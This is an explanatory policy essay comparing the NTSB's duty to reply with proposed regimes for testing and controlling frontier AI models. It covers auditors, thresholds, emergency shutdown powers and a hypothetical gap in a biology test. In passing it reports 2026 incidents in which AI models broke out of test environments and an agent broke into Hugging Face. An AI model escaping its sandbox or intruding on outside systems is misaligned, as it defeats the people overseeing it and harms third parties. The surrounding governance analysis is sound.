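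The board's influence depends heavily on a duty to reply. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* requires the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the FAA, to answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days. The answer must state whether the department intends to adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, with a timetable for whatever it will adopt and detailed reasons for whatever it refuses. The board publishes the recommendations and replies in a free online database. The department must also send Congress a yearly report on the airline recommendations it has refused or not yet carried out.

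The reported share of recommendations that lead to action depends on who is counting and what they count. The NTSB said in 2019 that it had issued more than 14,900 recommendations over its history and that recipients had acted favourably on more than 80% of them. That percentage covers every kind of transport and every recipient, including companies and states.

The FAA's record looks weaker. *Up in the Air*, an investigation by the journalists Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, examined 1,396 recommendations that the agency had received since 2000. The board had closed nearly a quarter of them because the FAA's action was unacceptable or because a later crash had led to a new recommendation. Another 187 were still open, and the board rated the FAA's response to about a third of those as unacceptable. If the open ones all date from the same period, the board closed roughly 60% of the total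 with better outcomes.

A simple count also gives minor and major recommendations equal weight. After a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo in 2009, killing 50 people, the NTSB made 25 new recommendations to the FAA and eventually closed ten of them after judging the FAA's response unacceptable.

Many of the FAA's refusals are due to cost. The NTSB can recommend whatever it thinks would save lives, but the FAA has to get its rules past the White House budget office, usually with an analysis showing that the benefits justify the costs, as its former head Randy Babbitt told the journalists. Some separation between investigating and rule-making is healthy. If investigators had to weigh costs, they might tone down their findings, and if they could impose rules directly, airlines might have to pay for changes that save very few lives.

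### Eighteen years of asking for one device

Aircraft in busy American airspace have to broadcast their position using a system called ADS-B Out. A receiver, ADS-B In, shows pilots nearby aircraft. The NTSB has recommended requiring the receiver since 2008, when the FAA was preparing a rule that covered only the broadcasts.

In 2021, after two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska, the board tried again, this time for commuter and charter flights. The FAA agreed that the receivers made flying safer but preferred to encourage operators to install them voluntarily. The board called this insufficient in 2022. The FAA took almost a year and a half to reply that its existing requirements were adequate, and repeated this in 2024, according to The Air Current, a trade publication.

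In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Neither had a full ADS-B In installation. The NTSB thought the technology might have made the pilots more aware of nearby traffic. It also blamed other failures, including a helicopter route that passed as little as 75 feet below the path of landing jets, so a receiver might not have prevented the crash.

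The NTSB made 50 recommendations after the collision. The FAA published its replies on 18 May 2026, the day they were due. It said it would start writing a rule on ADS-B equipment, but many of its other replies promised only a review or evaluation. The next day its head, Bryan Bedford, told senators the agency was making progress on 19 of the 35 recommendations addressed to it, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Administrator Bedford Updates Senate Commerce on Post DCA-Crash Safety Improvements* (2026). A spokesperson said the agency had fully dealt with seven.

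A Senate bill to require ADS-B In receivers fell one vote short in the House after the Pentagon withdrew its support. The House passed its own bill, but an NTSB analysis showed that it didn't require the receivers in any of the busy airspace where the NTSB had recommended them. On 17 November 2026 Senator Ted Cruz announced an agreement in principle to require them, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*. The next day, Walsh (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* that the provisions on military aircraft were still under negotiation.

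For 18 years the duty to reply didn't make the FAA act, but it did produce a dated public record of what the agency had refused and why. Victims' families and senators could use that record after the collision. When the US government's AI testers find a problem, no law requires anyone to answer them. A similar duty to reply would be easy to create and wouldn't turn testers into regulators. If CAISI or UK AISI recommended ten attempts per hacking task, the responsible minister or agency would have to adopt the recommendation or explain in public why one attempt was enough.

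Ninety days may be too long for AI, because a model can reach millions of users in that time. Serious findings would need an answer within a week or two. The law would also have to discourage vague replies, and could do so by treating "we are evaluating this" as a refusal after a second deadline.

Investigating accidents differs from measuring capabilities, since the NTSB usually starts with wreckage and a flight recorder, while AI evaluators are trying to prevent the first catastrophe. Air accident investigation is more like investigating AI incidents, such as those in 2026 when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments. An investigator of such an incident would have logs to study if the developer had kept them. Someone who misuses a downloaded open-weight model on a private machine may leave no evidence.

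In one way, though, an AI investigator could do better than the NTSB, which can't repeat a flight that crashed. If the developer has saved the exact model, its tools and a record of its inputs, investigators can run the same episode a hundred times to find out how often it goes wrong. They could then change one condition at a time to look for the cause. Developers would have to keep every released model and the logs of serious incidents for some years for this to work, much as airlines have to carry flight recorders.

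## How should responsibility be divided?

Most of the recent proposals for governing advanced AI would have someone other than the developer check its models. They agree much less on what the check should consist of. Someone has to decide which capability to test, how to test it, what score should trigger action, and who is competent to do the testing. One institution could make all four decisions, or several could share them.

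### Who should run the tests

Stein and colleagues offer a method for choosing the testers, which they drew from nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, medical software and company accounts. It has three steps:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. Severe or poorly understood risks, claims that are hard to verify and sensitive information all call for a public body or experts it appoints.
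2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them cheaply. If there are many audits and they don't involve sensitive information, private auditors will probably be more efficient.
3. Pick the type of auditor whose strengths fit the first two answers.

For AI, they therefore recommend that public bodies take a direct part in tests for critical dangers when those tests need deep access to a model, such as trying to draw out the hacking skills of a version without safeguards. Private firms under public oversight could audit a developer's governance and security, and run standard benchmarks through the ordinary customer interface. With so few leading developers, even a slow public body might keep up.

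People who disagree about how dangerous AI is will disagree at the first step. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), the longer version of the paper, rates each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on factors such as possible harm to outsiders, then averages the ratings. Accounting scores 1.43, aviation 2.43 and cybersecurity at nuclear plants 2.66. Advanced AI scores between 1.7 and 2.86. At the bottom of that range it looks less critical than cybersecurity at defence contractors (1.86), and at the top it would need closer public control than cybersecurity at nuclear plants.

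The researchers also acknowledge that they compared how regimes work but did not measure how well. Aviation counts as closely supervised, yet the FAA relied heavily on Boeing's own employees to check the 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The staffing estimates are the number of officials who do audit work in each US regime, scaled to an AI industry with $25 billion in revenue.

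| Regime | Officials doing audit work | Scaled to AI | Share with technical jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% |
| Power grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 | 70–90% |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% |
| Accounting | Under 30 | Under 30 | 70–90% |

Stein and colleagues conclude that a country like the US would need hundreds of people if AI turns out to be as critical as the industries with the most public involvement. They call their figures rough, and some are very rough. For the nuclear estimate, for example, they scaled up from about 40 officials in a small market whose size they had to guess, so a modest error in that guess would change the estimate by hundreds of people.

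The accounting figure can't include the PCAOB's inspectors. They make up most of the board's staff and produce more than 150 reports a year, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Leaving the audits to private firms therefore saves less public effort than the table suggests.

A second estimate gives a similar answer. The researchers assume that testing for one danger may take up to 12 auditors. Testing five developers for five dangers at the same time would then take up to 300 people (5 × 5 × 12). A team of 60 could test the developers one at a time, but with new models every few months, it would soon have a backlog.

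The method is much less useful for deciding who should write the tests. Stein and colleagues expect all types of auditor to help write them.

### Who would write the rules

The plan that gives government the largest role is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August 2026. Under it, Congress would list five dangers: weapons (such as chemical and biological ones), hacking, automated AI research, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A regulator could add to the list but not remove anything from it.

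Each developer would still write its own safety framework, setting out its tests and thresholds and explaining why the tests are sufficient. But the regulator would set a binding minimum for all frameworks and revise it on a fixed cycle. ARI wants developers to contribute what they know but insists that "input is different from authorship".

Government examiners would check whether a developer follows its framework (compliance) and whether the framework meets the federal minimum (adequacy). ARI would let accredited IVOs take over some compliance checks if a healthy market for IVOs develops, but it would never delegate adequacy checks. The FRONTIER Act would have IVOs judge adequacy from the start.

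*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving auditors far more freedom. They would follow a standard process but define their own metrics and criteria. An overseer, which the paper calls the "auditor of auditors", would need government approval for its standards.

The paper defines four assurance levels to show how far readers can trust an audit. At level 1, auditors spend a few weeks testing one system, mostly through the developer's programming interface. Level 2 takes months and adds staff interviews and access to internal documents and versions of the model without safeguards. Level 3 is ongoing, and auditors can see a model's inner workings and examine anything that worries them. Level 4 uses measures such as unannounced inspections and tamper-evident logs, which should catch a company that is actively deceiving its auditors.

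In January 2026 only level 1 was feasible. The paper projected that level 2 would become possible by mid-2026 and level 3 in early 2027 at the earliest.

The paper leaves open which safety standards a law should hold companies to, and notes that existing laws contain few substantive ones.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) focuses on the relationship between developer and auditor. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, assign them to jobs, and fund the system with fees from developers that opt in. The clearinghouse could write a test protocol into its accreditation standards, but its main purpose is to make auditors competent and independent.

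| | Capability tested | Test protocol | Threshold | Competence of testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | Congress names five dangers and the regulator can add more | Developers choose, subject to the regulator's minimum | Developers choose, subject to the regulator's minimum | The government hires examiners and accredits IVOs |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Auditors choose within four broad types of risk | Auditors choose | Company policy, existing law or industry practice | An overseer decides, under standards the government approves |
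| Federation of American Scientists | Left open | Left open, so probably the auditors | Left open | The clearinghouse decides |
| FRONTIER Act | The bill defines the catastrophes that count | IVOs propose and the under secretary approves | IVOs weigh benefits against catastrophic risk | The under secretary grants licences |

Other proposals are at an earlier stage. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei published an outline on 30 November 2026 that includes mandatory safety thresholds, independent tests that could lead the government to block a model, and evaluators who work inside the companies. Whoever wrote those thresholds would have more power than the evaluators. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced an outline of a bipartisan bill, the SAFE AI Act, in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs,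 Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The wording that would allocate these decisions was still to come.

Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, have called for a US-led standards body. It could draw on the companies that build most of the leading models, and one common protocol would be better than six private ones. But its standards would bind nobody without a law or contract, and other countries might not accept tests they had little part in writing. The body would also judge the developers asking for it, so its rules would have to specify whether they can vote or only give their views.

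### Strengths and weaknesses

Expertise is scarce whichever plan a government picks. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex. The plan in *Frontier AI Auditing* would draw on the widest pool of experts, because large audit firms could team up with small specialist groups and academics. ARI thinks the government could maintain the necessary skill but would eventually run short of people. CAISI's small budget and frequent changes of leadership are reasons to doubt that it could even maintain the skill, unless Congress provides the money and special hiring powers ARI asks for.

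The clearinghouse does most to make auditors independent of developers, because a developer couldn't choose a lenient auditor. Its weakness is the opt-in fee. If developers can also opt out, a developer that dislikes its audits can stop paying, and the clearinghouse may hesitate to upset its largest contributors. ARI would make developers pay into a fund that the regulator controls, limit how much of an IVO's income can come from one developer, and require both IVOs and government teams to rotate.

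Independence from politicians is harder to secure. The Federation of American Scientists argues that two Supreme Court decisions have weakened independent agencies. *Loper Bright* (2024) ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of such agencies. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting several governments appoint members of the overseer's board, so that no single government controls it. That would help, but Congress might well refuse to let foreign governments choose the people who discipline American auditors.

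Auditors who write their own tests can change them fastest. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that this freedom has a drawback, since loose standards encourage companies to shop for a favourable opinion, but it also warns that rigid standards turn audits into box-ticking. ARI's fixed cycle would give developers more certainty but could leave a bad test in force until the next review.

ARI has the best claim to democratic legitimacy. Elected representatives would name the dangers, a public regulator would set the minimum, and the scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Under *Frontier AI Auditing*, an auditor could end up deciding how much danger is acceptable if the law doesn't. The clearinghouse would have the same problem, even with government oversight.

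ARI's plan would also have the most legal force, but only if Congress passes it. The other two could begin without legislation if, for example, insurers or government departments required an audit before dealing with a developer. After *Loper Bright*, a law that merely requires "adequate" testing would be a weak basis for a rule about ten attempts, because a court could decide for itself what "adequate" means. Congress would do better to give the regulator explicit power over test protocols.

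ARI's plan would resist gaming by never letting the required margin of safety fall from one cycle to the next, so developers couldn't lobby it down. But this rule could also make mistakes hard to correct. Suppose faulty grading makes a test count harmless answers as dangerous. Correcting the grading would lower every model's score, and the regulator would have to prove that it was fixing an error rather than weakening the standard.

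In its later phases, ARI would have two examiners check compliance for each danger. If each has a 60% chance of spotting a problem and they work independently, at least one will spot it 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²). But if both rely on the same flawed test, the second examiner adds very little. *Frontier AI Auditing* is better at catching errors caused by a flawed test because its auditors can use different tests, but it does less to stop a developer from picking the auditor with the easiest test.

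### One body or two

Inspectors learn things that rule-writers can't see in a score, such as whether a supposedly closed test network was really closed. Stein and colleagues observe that public bodies in fields such as aviation and nuclear cybersecurity learned enough from continued access to companies' information to write more standardised guidelines, and that private auditors took on some of the work over time. This history suggests keeping inspection and standard-setting together at first and separating them later, if at all.

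A shortage of staff also favours a single body. If a government can find only 60 people who know how to test a model for dangerous biological skills, splitting them between two agencies could leave neither with enough. A single agency would also find it harder to blame someone else when a test fails.

One argument for separating standard-setting from inspection comes from the US Bank Board, which loosened its own capital rules when it couldn't afford to find hundreds of thrifts insolvent. An AI agency that did both jobs would face similar temptations. If it had cleared 12 models with its own biology test, admitting that the test was weak would cast doubt on all 12 decisions. An agency short of money might also write a standard that two people can apply in a day, when a proper test would take a dozen people a month.

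But separating standard-setting from inspection can produce bad rules too. The bodies that wrote accounting standards were separate from those that checked company accounts, and Enron still hid its debts. The NTSB can investigate crashes without having to defend the FAA's rules, but it has been asking for one device for 18 years. Two agencies may also be less separate than they look if the same president can dismiss the heads of both.

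A single agency can get some of the benefits of separation by taking the precautions the proposed EU taskforce would need, and by paying an outside team to repeat a sample of its work. A separate rule-writer would have more trouble acquiring the inspector's knowledge, because much of that knowledge comes from working with the models.

Who should be responsible probably depends on the decision. It makes sense for inspectors to write the protocol, because practical knowledge matters a lot there and outsiders can find mistakes by repeating the test. A legislature or a separate, publicly accountable official should set the threshold, because a body that has just seen a model's score will be most tempted to change it. ARI would put both decisions under one regulator, although it would allow Congress to divide the work among several agencies.

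### What two bodies need from each other

If a government separates the powers, the inspector needs a way to make the rule-writer consider its findings. ARI would require examiners to report immediately any imminent risk of severe harm that the standards miss. Less urgent findings would wait for the next review. A duty for the rule-writer to reply to those findings, like the duty for NTSB recommendations, would help. For a biology test, the public might see only a summary of the reply, while a legislative committee would receive the full version.

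The rule-writer also needs the power to issue an interim standard before a full review. Unlike an emergency order, which stops one developer's model, an interim standard would change the test for every developer at once and then expire. Congress gave America's workplace safety regulator a similar power in 1970. If workers face a grave danger, the regulator can issue a temporary standard that takes effect immediately, and then has six months to replace it with a permanent one. But courts read the power narrowly. In 2022 the Supreme Court blocked a temporary standard that required large employers to have their staff vaccinated or tested for Covid-19. A law on AI would have to state clearly that an inspector's test result can justify an interim standard, even if nobody has been hurt.

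A badly chosen trigger can make an emergency power useless to an inspector. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents, but only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A frightening result in a government test would therefore not allow a shutdown order. The breach that prompted the bill might not either, because OpenAI was internally testing the AI agent when it broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

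Developers need a way to appeal, and the proposals differ over whether the government or a judge acts first. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model immediately. The developer could then request an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could take the case to a federal court in Washington, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). Congress would receive a copy of every order.

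Anthropic's draft bill would reverse the sequence. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under ARI's plan, which falls in between, a senior official's order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

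If the court then takes three weeks to decide, the developer loses three weeks of sales under ARI's plan. Under Anthropic's draft, the public bears the risk for those weeks unless the judge grants a temporary order. Stopping the model first is easier to defend when the possible harm is irreversible, provided the government has to prove its case quickly.

Judges will rarely know enough biology to say whether a test was any good, but they can decide whether the inspector followed a published protocol and gave reasons for any departure from it. A technical panel with access to the same model could repeat the test and report whether it got the same result.

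The rule-writer, the inspector and any such panel all need the underlying data. A rule-writer who sees only a "pass" can't tell whether the model lacked a skill or the tester wrote a poor prompt. Stein and colleagues want public bodies to have a right to information from auditors as well as developers, because private auditors learn a great deal from their access but may have no incentive to share it. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests measuring how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, which is impossible if each auditor keeps its records to itself.

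Stein and colleagues recommend security clearances for auditors who do the deepest tests, because leaks can do harm. A shared archive could likewise show the exact tasks only to cleared staff.

### When the official biology test misses a danger

Suppose the official biology test has 200 written questions, and the law requires extra safeguards for any model that answers 70% of them correctly. A new model scores 55%. An inspector then shows it photographs of failed laboratory work, and it correctly tells beginners what went wrong in most of them. That skill could help someone trying to make a pathogen, and the written test didn't measure it. The developer has reported its score accurately, and the current rules don't require it to add safeguards.

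Under ARI's plan, the inspector would at first be a government examiner. Biological threats are already on the statutory list, so the regulator could add photographs to the test without a new law, but it would normally do so at the next review. If reviews were annual, a finding made a month after one review would wait 11 months for the next.

The government could stop the model sooner with an emergency order, but to keep the order in force, it would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The photographs show what the model can do, but they don't show that anyone is about to misuse it, so a judge might refuse to uphold the order.

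ARI also suggests that developers halt whenever someone disputes whether a safeguard is adequate. This developer was below the threshold, so it may have no safeguard to dispute. The regulator could still argue that the framework must explain why its tests are sufficient, and that the explanation is now plainly wrong.

Under *Frontier AI Auditing*, an auditor could add the photographs to its own tests within days and tell the developer's board what it found. Whether it would find anything depends on the assurance level. A level 1 audit can't detect abilities that take sophisticated effort to draw out, while a level 2 audit includes attacks beyond the standard ones. The overseer could then tell other auditors to use photographs too. But the overseer's penalties apply to auditors, so the developer could keep selling the model unless a law or a contract stopped it.

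The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO report that the developer's framework is inadequate, if the IVO's approved plan allowed the extra test. The developer would have to reply but could leave the model on sale. If the 200 questions were part of the under secretary's minimum requirements, changing them for everyone would require new regulations and a public consultation. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the model only if the danger was imminent and catastrophic.

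| | Who can change the test | How fast | The model meanwhile, if the danger is imminent | The model meanwhile, if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | The regulator | At the next fixed review | An official can halt it for 72 hours, and longer if the government goes to court | It probably stays in use |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Each auditor for its own audits, and the overseer for common standards | Days for one audit, longer for all of them | The developer decides, unless a law or contract intervenes | The developer decides |
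| FRONTIER Act | The under secretary, for the minimum requirements | Often more than a year | The Secretary can suspend it, at first for up to 45 days | It stays in use while the developer responds |

The clearinghouse would mainly change who runs the next test. Because it would choose the auditor neutrally, the developer could not switch to a friendlier firm after an auditor found the problem. But the clearinghouse might itself send a different auditor, who would know nothing about the photographs unless the first auditor had to share its records.

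Under the other plans, as under the FRONTIER Act, a critical report would not by itself lead to a shutdown. Anthropic's draft would be even less likely to stop the model, because the government would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

An interim standard would suit this case better. For six months, every covered developer would have to run the photograph test and send the results to the regulator. A model that scored above a provisional threshold would have to refuse help with photographs of laboratory work, except for customers whose identity and purpose the developer had checked. Other customers could still use the model for everything else. A developer that disputed its score could ask a panel to repeat the test, but the restriction would stay in place in the meantime. The restriction would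 lapse after six months if the regulator hadn't adopted a permanent test.

Some legitimate researchers would temporarily lose a useful tool, and the provisional score would be partly a guess. But the rule would also cover the developer's rivals, whose models may have the same skill and have passed the same 200 questions, which don't measure it.
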